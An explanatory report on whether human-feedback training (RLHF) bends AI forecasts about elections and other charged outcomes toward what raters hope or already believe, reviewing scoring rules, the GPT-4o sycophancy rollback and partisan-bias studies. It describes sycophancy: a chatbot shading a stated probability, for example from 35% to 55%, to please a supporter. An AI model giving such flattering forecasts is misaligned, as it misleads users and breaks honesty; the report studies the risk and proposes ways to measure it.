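# Human feedback on AI predictions about politically or emotionally charged outcomes

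## How people's ratings shape an AI's forecasts

Human feedback means people's judgements of an AI system's answers. Developers train the system on these judgements so that it produces more of what people rated highly. Raters can often check an answer immediately, as with a sum or the date of a battle, but they usually rate a forecast about next month's election or a relative's chances of surviving an illness before the outcome has happened, so they can judge it only by how good it seems.

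People care how elections and illnesses turn out. The worry is that they will rate a forecast more highly if it predicts what they hope for or matches what they already believe, and that an AI trained on their ratings will learn to make such forecasts.

Nobody seems to have a good count of how many people ask chatbots to predict elections. Even for election questions in general, the count depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people in mid-October. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a figure of 21% from the polling centre AP-NORC, which asked more loosely whether people had used, or planned to use,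 AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Most of the election users in Pew's survey wanted to learn candidates' positions (76%) or check something they had heard (71%). A local news account of the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), does not include predicting the winner among the purposes it lists.

Chatbots will predict an election result if pressed. Two weeks before the vote, Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, asked ten chatbots who would win and allowed each one answer. All ten predicted that the Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without access to the polls, six predicted that the Republicans would win the Senate. The evidence available to a chatbot can therefore clearly change its forecast. It is much harder to find out whether people's past ratings also change it.

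### Scoring a forecast

A *probability forecast* is a stated chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as "Candidate A has a 35% chance of winning the seat on election day." "Candidate A is looking strong" does not qualify, because no result could show it to be wrong. A forecast question reaches *resolution* when a source that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as the certified count, settles it as yes or no.

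Suppose a user wants candidate A to win and asks a chatbot for A's chances some weeks before the vote. The chatbot gives two answers, one putting A at 35% and the other at 55%, and asks the user to choose between them. Both answers are well written and mention the polls. The user picks one, and the developer receives that choice as a rating.

After the vote, anyone can score both answers, usually with the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome.

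| Forecast for A | Score if A wins | Score if A loses |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225 | (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225 |
| 55% | (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025 | (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025 |

The 35% answer scores better if A loses, and the 55% answer scores better if A wins. That holds even if 35% was exactly right, since candidates with a 35% chance win about one race in three. One election is therefore weak evidence about which answer was better, while a hundred such races are stronger evidence. If 35 of the hundred candidates win, a forecaster who said 35% each time has an average Brier score of 0.2275, and one who said 55% each time averages 0.2675 (lower is better). The honest number scores better over the long run, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*.

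*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Someone who picks one candidate by coin toss from each of many two-way races, and gives every one of them a 50% chance, will be well calibrated but will get a Brier score of 0.25 every time and won't help anyone predict the winners. Poor calibration, however, does show that something has gone wrong. If a chatbot told the hopeful supporters of a hundred candidates that their candidate had a 55% chance of winning, and 35 of the candidates won, the 20-point gap would be plain to anyone who kept the records, but no single supporter would have seen it.

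### From a rating to a trained model

Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots through a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so developers first train it on example questions with good answers. Next, they gather *preference data*, which are records of which of two or more answers a person chose, and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people will prefer. Last, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

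Raters are either paid annotators or ordinary users. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, which Lambert reproduces, an annotator talks with the model and marks a preference between two replies on an eight-point scale. Ordinary users choose between two replies during a chat or click a thumbs up or thumbs down.

This process keeps very little of what the rater was thinking. Even a rating on the eight-point scale is reduced to which answer the rater preferred before the reward model trains on it. In the election example, the record would hold the user's question, the two answers, and the rater's preference for 55% over 35%. It would be the same whether the rater found the 55% answer better argued or simply liked it more. It also wouldn't contain the election result, because the election has not taken place. Lambert makes the related point that in preference data generally, the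 chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. When the question is a sum, a careful annotator can at least notice that both answers are wrong.

The reward model learns from many records of raters' choices to give any text a single score. It is trained so that the gap between two texts' scores predicts how often people would choose one over the other. If raters have tended to choose the more optimistic number, an optimistic number can raise a text's score, even on questions that no human rated.

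Human ratings are only one of the things that shape a modern chatbot, which limits how much they can distort its forecasts. For problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers now reward the model for passing the check. AI systems also do some of the rating that people used to do, though according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "do users like them" among the qualities the company tries to reward in ChatGPT's answers, along with correctness, helpfulness and safety.

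The same post describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, after training that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The episode suggests that ratings can push a model toward agreement, but the post does not discuss forecasts, so whether ratings would also change a stated probability remains open.

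*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines *sycophancy* as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even against factual accuracy or sound judgment. Its formal analysis uses a narrower definition, agreement with a stance that is false. The narrower definition fits forecasts badly, because a prediction such as "A will win" is neither true nor false when it is made, and a user who merely hopes for A has asserted nothing. The probability an AI gives can still be wrong. A chatbot that has good grounds for putting A's chances at 35% but answers 55% because the user seems to want A to win is sycophantic in the broad sense, even if A goes on to win.

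### The argument in five premises

Put together, these pieces make an argument that human feedback bends an AI's forecasts toward what people want or expect to hear. It needs two more terms. A *welcome* forecast gives a high chance to the outcome the rater wants. An *expected* forecast is close to what the rater already believed, whether or not the rater likes it. The argument runs:

1. Raters judge a forecast before resolution.
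2. They find a forecast more credible when it is welcome or expected.
3. This raises its rating beyond what its accuracy warrants.
4. Training passes the bias on from the ratings to the model.
5. The model's own forecasts move toward what users hope or believe.

Each of these five links can fail while the others hold. No study appears to have followed one set of forecasts through all five, so the evidence comes from separate studies of voters reading polls, patients hearing test results, forecasters in tournaments and AI systems under test. A solid finding about one link may still leave the next uncertain.

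The claim that people rate forecasts before the outcome is known looks the safest, since they rate a forecast when they read it. But this depends on how ratings are collected, and developers could change that. They could wait for the election result and score the forecast against it. They could also train the model on past elections whose results it has not seen.

A user may find a forecast credible because they hope it is true or because it fits what they already believe, and hopes and beliefs can favor different forecasts. Suppose a user wants candidate A to win but expects a loss after a month of bad polls. This user would like to hear that A has a 55% chance of winning but expects to hear 35%. If people mostly trust what fits their beliefs, the user will find 35% more convincing, and training a chatbot on such users' ratings would move its forecasts toward conventional opinion. If people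 mostly trust what they hope for, training would make the forecasts more optimistic. Researchers need to measure both what people want and what they believe to distinguish these effects.

Raters' views of a forecast's credibility do not automatically lead to undeserved ratings. A rater may privately doubt the 35% forecast and still rate it higher for setting out the polling clearly. Paid annotators work from written instructions that can tell them to put accuracy first, although Lambert lists it as an open question whether they follow the instructions or their own values. A rater who knows the race well will also hold beliefs close to the truth, so it is sensible for that rater to judge a forecast partly by how close it is to those beliefs. Higher ratings for expected forecasts are a bias only to the extent that they exceed what the forecasts' accuracy justifies. The relevant quantity is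 the *agreement bonus*, the extra rating a forecast gets for being welcome or expected when its accuracy is held fixed.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed an existing set of human comparisons and found that a match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. This is some evidence that raters favor agreement, though it is not specific to forecasts.

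Whether training passes on a bias depends partly on who else is rating. If candidate B's supporters are as numerous and as partial as A's, the two biases cancel out when nothing in the questions reveals who is asking. But people often reveal their side. Someone who writes "I've been knocking on doors for A since June, what are our chances?" has told the chatbot which number would please them. Shapira and colleagues allow for this in their analysis, where a stance can be explicit, implied by the question's framing and tone, or built up over a long conversation. When the data contains such cues, ratings from both camps train the reward model to favour whatever suits the person asking. Adding more raters from the other side would not remove that tendency.

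Even then, the number itself might not change. Training could teach a chatbot to sound warmer about A, opening with the good news and mentioning the volunteers' enthusiasm, while still saying 35%. That would change its tone but not its Brier score. The argument's stronger conclusion is that training changes the number too, and someone could check this without waiting for the election. They could ask the same chatbot about the same two-way race twice, once as a supporter of A and once as a supporter of B. If it gives A a 55% chance the first time and B a 55% chance the second, the two answers add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong whoever wins.

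## What makes a forecast welcome to the person rating it

A supporter of candidate A may like a 55% forecast of A winning because it gives the result they want a good chance, because it is close to what they already thought, because it implies that many others share their politics, or because it lets them stop worrying. The word "agreeable" covers all of these reasons, and a study that measures only whether people prefer agreeable forecasts can't separate them.

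People usually expect the outcome they hope for. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 87% of Republicans expected Trump to win and 90% of Democrats expected Harris to, according to Bright Line Watch's *America confronts the state of its politics in 2024*. *Partisan Wishful Thinking in Polarized Times* also reports that nine in ten voters expect their own candidate to win, up sharply from two decades ago. When one of these voters gives a high rating to a forecast that their candidate will win, the rating doesn't show whether they liked the forecast because they wanted that outcome or because they already expected it.

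### Flattery and reassurance

Flattery often lies in the words around the number. "A has a 35% chance, because the other side has spent three times as much" is kinder to A's supporters than "A has a 35% chance, because voters have heard A's ideas and dislike them." Both forecasts will get the same Brier score. Reassurance can also come without a welcome prediction. A chatbot might tell a worried supporter that A will probably lose but that a rout is very unlikely, and the supporter may feel better for it. (Reassurance matters even more to patients, whose worry may itself do harm.)

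People also infer a forecaster's loyalties from the forecast. In *Social Perception of Forecasters*, Stavrova (2019) asked 296 students at a Dutch university to read about a legal expert who predicted whether a contested surveillance law would take effect. The expert hadn't said what he wanted, but the students rated his support for the law at 5.76 on a nine-point scale if he predicted that it would take effect, and at 3.64 if he predicted that it wouldn't.

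Stating a preference openly did not fully stop people from inferring a forecaster's wishes from his forecast. In another of Stavrova's experiments, 192 people read about Jack, who supports a political party and approves of its program. They thought he had a weaker desire for his party to win if he called its chances "very slim" (7.16 out of 9) than if he called them "very good" (7.99), and that he identified with it less. Across 28 other predictions, people were most inclined to read a wish into a forecast about an outcome that people disagree about, such as an election result.

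Stavrova's forecasters were human. If people judge chatbots the same way, a rater might mark down the 35% forecast because the chatbot seems to be on the other side, even if they think 35% is about right.

### Supporters who expect to lose

Partisans who think their side will lose are best able to separate what they hope for from what they expect, like the user who wanted A to win but expected a loss after a month of bad polls.

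*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a precise way to describe the two possible biases. Suppose a supporter gives A a 40% chance and is about to see a poll that is equally likely to be good or bad for A. If a good poll would move the supporter's estimate to 50% and a bad one to 30%, the average is still 40%, as it should be, because someone who can predict which way the next poll will move them should already have moved. But if the bad poll would lower the estimate only to 36%, the average is 43%, and the supporter's belief tends to drift toward A whatever the polls show.

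If a person is biased toward A, this average is higher than their starting belief, whatever that belief is. If they have a confirmatory bias, their belief drifts toward whichever outcome they already think likely enough. A supporter who gives A only a 20% chance would therefore drift up if the bias follows their wishes, and could drift down if it follows their expectations.

Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, studied *desirability bias*, which means giving more weight to evidence because it points to an outcome one wants. They recruited 900 US residents online before the 2016 presidential election and asked whom they wanted to win. Participants then showed whom they expected to win by moving a pointer between the two candidates' names, placing it closer to the expected winner's name the more confident they were. The researchers turned away anyone who wanted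 neither candidate to win or put the pointer exactly in the middle. They also filled about half the places with people who wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. They analyzed 811 participants, after excluding people for reasons such as failing an attention check or admitting to careless or dishonest answers.

| | Expected Trump to win | Expected Clinton to win |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted Trump to win | 127 | 314 |
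| Wanted Clinton to win | 91 | 279 |

Each participant then read a short passage about national polls, with a bar chart. The passage emphasized that either Clinton or Trump, chosen at random, was likely to win. Real polls were close enough to make both versions believable. Participants then moved the pointer again, and the researchers measured on a 100-point scale how far it had shifted toward the outcome the passage emphasized.

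In a preregistered analysis, people changed their beliefs more when the polls favored the candidate they wanted. The effect was small but clear. Desirability accounted for about 4% of the variation in belief change not explained by other factors (partial eta squared = .04, 90% confidence interval .02 to .06).

Expectation had a larger effect (.09), but in the opposite direction to confirmation bias. People moved more when the polls contradicted what they expected. This may reflect the limits of the pointer scale rather than a preference for being contradicted. Many participants began almost certain of the winner, near one end of the scale, so they had little room to move toward a poll that confirmed their view and much more room to move toward one that contradicted it.

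To reduce this ceiling problem, Tappin and colleagues looked only at the 370 participants who had started within 25 points of the middle. The median shift was now about the same for contradicting polls (2.01 points) and confirming ones (1.78), but the gap between desirable polls (3.08) and undesirable ones (0.71) remained. They also looked at the 189 least confident participants, but these were too few and too unevenly divided among the conditions, so they generated 2,000 artificial scores from the group's averages and spread. These scores again showed a desirability effect and almost no confirmation effect, but the simulation adds little because artificial scores contain no more information than the 189 people they came from. The researchers therefore found no separate confirmation bias, but the evidence for its absence is weaker than the evidence for desirability bias because it depends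 on an unplanned check that dropped more than half the sample.

The ceiling also distorted the comparison between Trump's and Clinton's supporters. At first, Trump's supporters seemed more biased (.07) than Clinton's (.01, not statistically significant). But far more of Clinton's supporters already expected their candidate to win, and many were nearly certain, so favorable polls could hardly raise their confidence. When the researchers removed the 192 participants with the most extreme starting views, the effects were .07 for Trump's supporters and .04 for Clinton's, and the difference was no longer significant.

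Another experiment from the same election suggests the opposite. In *Partisan mathematical processing of political polling statistics*, Niemi, Woodring and colleagues (2019) asked voters to do mental arithmetic about invented county polls. One problem put a candidate ahead by 57% to 35% and asked how many of 523 residents would vote for the leader (the answer is 298). Trump voters who expected Trump to win guessed too low when Clinton led. Trump voters who expected Clinton to win guessed too low only when Trump led, even though a Trump lead was presumably the news they hoped for.

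Voters' expectations seem to matter in the arithmetic task and hardly at all in the pointer task. But the groups in the arithmetic study were small, with 49 pessimistic Trump voters judging Clinton's lead and 54 judging Trump's. The tasks also differ a good deal, since a voter can miscalculate a county's vote without changing their mind about who will win the country.

### Later elections

The studies nearest to a repeat of Tappin and colleagues' experiment in a later election changed its design. In *Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns*, Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller (2022) studied 2,000 Americans in the fall of 2020. They tried to give everyone the same starting belief, rather than look for people with unusual combinations of hope and belief, by showing participants 100 past results from similar districts that centered on a tie. Participants then saw three polls of an invented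 race between a Democrat and a Republican, in which one candidate's share rose from 51% to 54% to 58%. After each poll, they stated the vote share they expected.

The researchers estimated how much weight people gave a new poll relative to their prior beliefs, where 0 means ignoring the poll and 0.5 means weighing the two equally. Democrats gave polls labeled Fox News a weight of 0.41 when the Democrat was gaining and 0.13 when the Republican was. For polls labeled MSNBC, the figures were 0.29 and 0.19. Republicans gave polls a weight of about 0.15 whichever candidate was ahead. After three Fox polls showing the Democrat gaining, Democrats expected that candidate to get 57% and Republicans expected 54%.

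Stoetzer and colleagues only partly replicated the bias that Tappin and colleagues had found in both camps after allowing for the ceiling. Democrats learned more from welcome polls, but Republicans did not. One of Stoetzer and colleagues' speculative explanations is that Biden's growing support in the real race may have made a Democratic surge more believable to Democrats. That would be an effect of prior beliefs, which can look like wishful thinking.

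Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Wishful thinking in response to events*, surveyed 2,019 Germans before and after the 2021 federal election about which parties would form the government. People tended to expect the parties they liked to be in it, even after the votes were in. But once they knew the result, the expectations of rival groups moved closer together or shifted in parallel, never further apart. This doesn't refute the American findings, because an election result is much harder to explain away than a poll. It does show that partisans' hopeful expectations at one point in time are poor evidence that they are bending new information to suit themselves.

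### When a grim forecast helps the cause

It is harder to say whether climate campaigners would welcome a forecast of severe warming. They don't want the warming, but the forecast matches what they expect and suggests that they were right to raise the alarm.

Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, studied how people respond to good and bad news about the climate. In *How do People Really Think about Climate Change*, a 2018 lecture at the London School of Economics, Sunstein described an experiment with 302 Americans. The researchers sorted participants into strong, moderate and weak believers in man-made climate change. All read that many scientists expected warming of up to 6°F, then gave their own estimates. The researchers next asked them to suppose that prominent scientists had revised the forecast, either down to 1–5°F or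 up to 7–11°F.

Strong believers raised their estimates by nearly 2 degrees after the bad news and lowered them by 0.9 after the good news. Weak believers lowered theirs by about 1 degree after the good news and hardly changed them after the bad news. Moderates changed theirs by about 1.5 degrees after either kind of news. In a version without the initial 6-degree figure, weak believers responded to bad news, but still less than to good news.

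Sunstein suggested that strong believers may want vindication. He also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on what people want, based on the shape of their earlier beliefs. Tappin and colleagues discussed the same experiment and favored the vindication explanation, arguing that objectively bad news may be "subjectively *desirable*" to a committed activist. They thought their own study avoided this problem because few people have a stake in their favorite candidate losing.

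They are probably right about that, but the same reasoning is risky as a general method. If researchers assume that any news people accept must be secretly desirable to them, no result could ever count against desirability bias. Researchers can avoid this by asking people beforehand which outcome they would prefer and, separately, which forecast would show that they had been right.

Kube, Wullenkord and colleagues (2023), in *How people update their beliefs about climate change*, also objected that the climate experiment asked about only one belief and used made-up projections. In two preregistered experiments with 278 and 306 people, they used real scientific projections for a range of consequences of climate change, and found that people did not give more weight to good news than to bad. This counts against a general preference for optimistic climate forecasts, but leaves open whether campaigners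 in particular prefer grim ones.

### Belief changes are not ratings

None of these experiments asked people to rate a forecast the way chatbot users do. Tappin and colleagues measured how far people changed their minds, but a rater can fully believe an unwelcome forecast and still give it a thumbs down for being blunt.

Tappin told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the study tested "only bias in belief revision" and not biased evaluation of new information. According to the paper, confirmation bias might still appear when people evaluate information, and further analysis of the data supported treating evaluation and belief revision separately. People could therefore give higher ratings to forecasts they expected, even if those forecasts are no more likely to change their minds. For the argument about AI training, the experiment is good evidence that wishes affect how people take in a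 forecast, but only indirect evidence about how they would rate it.

### Measuring the agreement bonus

The direct approach would be to collect ratings and compute the agreement bonus from them. For welcome forecasts, this takes a two-by-two design, which keeps the effect of accuracy separate. Researchers prepare forecasts that are welcome and accurate, welcome and inaccurate, unwelcome and accurate, and unwelcome and inaccurate, and ask people to rate them before the outcomes are known. Here are some invented average ratings out of 5:

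| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Unwelcome | 3.3 | 3.0 |

These imaginary raters give accurate forecasts 4.2 if welcome and 3.3 if unwelcome. They give inaccurate forecasts 3.9 if welcome and 3.0 if unwelcome, so the agreement bonus is 0.9 in both cases. Accuracy adds 0.3, whether or not the forecast is welcome. The raters therefore reward accuracy, but they reward agreement three times as much, and they rate a welcome but inaccurate forecast (3.9) above an unwelcome but accurate one (3.3).

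Comparing the ratings of welcome and unwelcome forecasts without accounting for accuracy could misstate the bonus for being welcome. If 80% of the welcome forecasts were accurate and only 20% of the unwelcome ones were, their average ratings would be 4.14 and 3.06. The gap of 1.08 would overstate the bonus, because part of it is a deserved reward for accuracy.

The simplest way to hold accuracy fixed is to show both camps the same forecast. A forecast that gives A a 55% chance of winning is welcome to A's supporters and unwelcome to B's, but its accuracy is the same for both. One camp may give more generous ratings overall, so both camps should also rate forecasts that favor B.

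Forecasts are hard to sort into accurate and inaccurate, because a single miss doesn't show that a 70% forecast was wrong. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 90%. The overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is on about seven questions out of ten. The forecaster who says 70% does better only in the long run, with an average score of 0.21 against 0.25 (lower is better).

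If the questions are independent, the overconfident forecaster will still be level or ahead about 38% of the time after ten questions, but under 2% of the time after a hundred. Races decided on the same night are not independent, because polls often miss in the same direction everywhere, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred independent questions. Researchers should therefore judge a source's accuracy by its average score over many resolved questions, rather than grade each forecast by whether its event happened.

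In the invented table, most of the people who received a welcome forecast would also have expected it, so the 0.9 combines agreement with their hopes and agreement with their expectations. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask raters for their own probability as well as their preferred outcome, and recruit enough people whose hopes and expectations differ. If nine in ten supporters expect to win, an ordinary sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 who expect to lose. Tappin and colleagues reserved places for people whose hopes and expectations differed, and had 405 of them.

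## Whether wishes or prior beliefs make people distrust unwelcome political forecasts

Political scientists have come closer to measuring an agreement bonus for polls than for forecasts. A pre-election poll measures how people say they would vote today, but many readers take it as a sign of who will win. In several experiments, partisans rated polls that differed only in their results, and they trusted a poll more when it favored their own side. The usual explanation is *motivated reasoning*, reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. This is probably partly right, but most of these experiments can't establish it, because someone who didn't care who won would often give the same ratings.

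### Ratings of polls

Madson and Hillygus (2019) ran two experiments for *All the Best Polls Agree with Me*. In the first, 600 Americans saw a graph of a supposed Gallup poll on whether immigrants from Muslim countries should have to register with the government. Some saw a clear majority in favor (61% to 34%), others an equally clear majority against, and the rest a near tie (48% to 47%). All three groups got the same description of the polling method. Participants rated the poll's accuracy, trustworthiness and informativeness on five-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score.

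People who agreed with the majority opinion in the poll rated the poll two to three points higher than people who disagreed with the majority, or roughly 0.6 to 0.9 of a point on the original five-point scale. When the poll showed a near tie, ratings from the two sides did not differ significantly.

The second experiment was part of a national survey of 1,448 people in October 2016. Participants saw a poll in which Clinton led Trump by either 51% to 42% or 47% to 46%. When Clinton had the large lead, her supporters rated the poll about three points higher than Trump's supporters did. When her lead was one point, the two groups' ratings again did not differ significantly, so Trump's supporters didn't simply distrust all polls.

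The election experiment had no version with Trump far ahead because the researchers thought nobody would believe it. Only 57% of participants correctly recalled Clinton's lead afterwards, although the results were much the same among those who did. More importantly for the argument about AI, Madson and Hillygus asked people whom they supported but not whom they expected to win, so the three-point gap could come from either their preferences or their expectations.

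Partisans look less biased when they can say that two polls are equally good. In *If my candidate is behind, the poll must be biased* (Kuru, Traugott and Pasek, 2016), 299 people read a news story about two polls of equal quality, one with Clinton ahead by 49% to 43% and the other with Trump ahead by the same margin. Seventy percent correctly said that the polls were equally accurate. The others almost always chose the poll that favored their side. A chatbot that asks users to pick the better of two answers may not let them say that the answers are equally good. Users who would have said so might then choose at random, or they might also favor their own side.

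The same researchers tested whether visible differences in poll quality would reduce this bias. They showed another 320 people one poll with a large, nationally representative sample and one with a poor online sample, along with an expert's explanation of why the first was better. When the better poll had Trump ahead, Republicans rated it as more accurate, but Democrats on average rated the two as equally accurate. When it had Clinton ahead, Democrats rated it as more accurate, and Republicans on average rated the two as equally accurate.

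Kuru and colleagues took this as a sign that partisans' minds were made up, but the finding seems milder than that. People who disliked the better poll's result gave it the same credit as the poor one. If a developer pooled ratings like these from both parties, the better poll would still get the higher rating overall.

*When polls disagree*, a paper on an experiment before the same election, also reports that partisan bias was weaker when the polls visibly differed in quality. More educated people were better at identifying the good polls, while less educated people became less biased. *Motivated Reasoning in the Perceived Credibility of Public Opinion Polls* reports that, in an experiment with 1,211 Americans, people found polls on gun control and abortion less credible when the majority opinion differed from their own. There was some evidence that a detailed account of the polling method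 reduced this bias. The people who knew most about politics were especially inclined to doubt an unwelcome poll.

### Ratings of forecasts and of AI answers

Election forecasts, unlike polls, often state a probability. Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public?*, built a website that forecast the 2022 elections for governor in 33 US states. It gave the Republican Brian Kemp, for example, a 73% chance of winning Georgia. In the two weeks before the vote, 1,020 people from 15 of the states looked at the forecast for their own state and rated its accuracy, fairness, reliability, trustworthiness and clarity. Republicans' trust depended on which party the forecast favored, and they trusted forecasts of a Republican win more than Democrats trusted forecasts of a Democratic one.

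Participants also explained in their own words why they trusted or distrusted the forecast. Before the election, the most common reason for trust, given in 25% of responses, was that the forecast fitted what they already knew or believed. Only 8% mentioned its use of polls, and 6% its scientific methods. This is only weak evidence that expectations matter more than wishes, since few people would write that they trust a forecast because they like it. After the election, 38% said they trusted the forecast because it had matched the result, and only 7% mentioned their earlier beliefs.

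Correctness also mattered more than partisanship in an experiment with simulated elections. For *In Dice We Trust* (2024), Yang, Mortenson and colleagues had 498 Americans each choose a candidate and follow ten invented presidential races. In each race, participants saw a forecast, learned who had won, and then rated the forecast. They consistently trusted a forecast more if it had favored the winner. They also tended to trust it more if it had favored their own candidate, but this effect was weaker and sometimes too small to distinguish from zero. However, the researchers had chosen forecasts of similar quality, so participants were penalizing those that had favored the loser largely for bad luck.

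No published experiment seems to have asked partisans to rate an AI's political forecasts. The nearest evidence is from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which asked people whether AI responses on political issues were fair, whether they included their own view, and whether they could trust the AI, among other things. Responses that leaned liberal or conservative got the most approval from the side they leaned toward. A balanced response did well with both sides, with average scores above 0.60 from each. Answers to the trust questions followed the same general pattern.

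This is good evidence that people prefer AI answers that favor their own views, but it is hard to apply to forecasts. People can reasonably want a summary of a political debate to include their own view, but a forecast can't be adjusted to satisfy both sides. If the evidence gives A a 35% chance, answering 50% would be wrong, even if it might seem balanced.

People may also react less defensively to a machine than to a person. According to a research summary from the Institute for Public Relations, partisans showed less bias in judging the credibility of fact-checks labeled as coming from AI. The bias persisted when the label credited human experts, alone or working with AI. If people treat forecasts the same way, the polling experiments may overstate how harshly they would rate unwelcome forecasts from a chatbot.

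### Distrust without a motive

Suppose a rater gives A an 80% chance of beating B and then comes across an unfamiliar source. The rater thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable, naming the right winner 90% of the time, or worthless, naming a winner by coin flip.

From the rater's point of view, a reliable source has a 74% chance of naming A. This is the sum of a 72% chance that A wins and the source is right (0.8 × 0.9) and a 2% chance that B wins and the source is wrong (0.2 × 0.1). A reliable source therefore has a 26% chance of naming B. A source that flips a coin has a 50% chance of naming either. Since the rater began by thinking the two kinds of source equally likely, the chance that this source is reliable equals a reliable source's chance of making the forecast it made, divided by the sum of both kinds' chances of making that forecast.

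| The source's forecast | Chance of it from a reliable source | Chance of it from a coin flip | Chance that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A will win" | 74% | 50% | 0.74 / 1.24 = 60% |
| "B will win" | 26% | 50% | 0.26 / 0.76 = 34% |

This calculation doesn't depend on what the rater wants. Someone who dreads an A victory but gives it an 80% chance would reach the same figures. A supporter of B who gives A only a 20% chance would put 60% trust in a source that names B and 34% in one that names A. If supporters on both sides expect their own candidate to win, they will put about 25 points more trust in a source that agrees with them, which will look just like partisan bias.

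Someone can distrust a source and still learn from it. After hearing "B will win", the first rater should lower their estimate of A's chances from 80% to 63%, even though they now suspect the source is worthless.

This unbiased reasoning could explain much of the polling experiments' results. Most partisans expect their own side to win, so a large Clinton lead probably surprised Trump's supporters more than Clinton's. A near tie would have surprised both camps more equally, and the gap in their ratings did disappear when the poll was close. The same reasoning may also explain why politically knowledgeable people were the most skeptical of unwelcome polls, if they already had firmer expectations.

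Madson and Hillygus anticipated this objection and replied that people with similar prior beliefs had judged the poll's credibility differently depending on its result. But the unbiased rater does that too, starting from the same prior belief and ending with 60% trust in one forecast and 34% in the other.

They also found that supporters of both candidates became more enthusiastic about their own candidate after seeing a poll with Clinton far ahead, by about half a point on a nine-point scale. This is hard to explain as a response to the poll's information, since the same news moved the two groups in opposite directions. But enthusiasm for a candidate is different from expecting the candidate to win, so the finding doesn't show why people trusted or distrusted the poll.

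Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem affects a whole family of experiments. In designs they call "outcome switching", researchers describe the same methods as leading to either a welcome or an unwelcome result. This changes how much people like the result, but it also changes other things that affect their reasoning, such as surprise in the example of the unfamiliar source, so the researchers can't attribute the difference in ratings to motivation. The paper makes the same criticism of experiments that attribute identical information to one party or the other, because a Democrat may have reasons for trusting Democratic sources other than wanting them to be right.

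Druckman and McGrath made a related argument in 2019 about research on climate attitudes. Two people who both want the truth about the climate can trust different scientists or reports. Each will then reject evidence that the other accepts, even if neither is reasoning toward a preferred conclusion.

The political scientist Andrew Little points out that a person's wishes may also have shaped their beliefs before the experiment began. Suppose the evidence gives A even odds, but a supporter's wishes double the odds to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. A bad poll then cuts the odds that the evidence supports to 1 to 2. The supporter's wishes double these too, so their stated belief falls to even odds, or 50%. An unbiased person who started at 67% and saw the same poll would also end at 50%. Researchers who knew only what each person believed before and after the poll could not tell which one was biased.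 So even if partisans respond to a new poll as an unbiased person would, their forecasts may still reflect their hopes.

### Making good and bad news equally surprising

Researchers can separate wishes from expectations by recruiting people who expect their side to lose, as Tappin, van der Leer and McKay did before the 2016 election. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, instead tailored the news to each person's beliefs, so that they found the welcome and unwelcome versions equally likely. This method works even for people who expect what they want.

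Participants answered questions about politically charged facts. In one, they read that the US rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and estimated the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. They gave their median guess, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

Participants then saw a message saying that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. They weren't told which source it was, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

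Someone who guesses 60 is in effect saying that the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60. As far as they know, True News and Fake News are then each equally likely to send either message, so neither message gives them a reason to change their mind about the source. The same is true in the election example if the rater gives A a 50% chance instead of 80%. A reliable source and a coin flip are then equally likely to name A, so the rater's trust should stay at 50% whichever candidate the source names.

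Thaler assumed that Republicans would prefer to believe that the murder rate had risen under Obama, and that Democrats would prefer to believe it had not. If Republicans trust a "greater than" message more than a "less than" message, and Democrats do the opposite, surprise can't explain the difference.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analyzed 897 people who preferred one party to the other and had passed attention checks. On average, they thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be from True News if it favored their party (standard error 0.6). The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. People trusted favorable political messages about 4 points more than messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, and trusted unfavorable ones about 5 points less. A preregistered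 replication a year later confirmed the main results.

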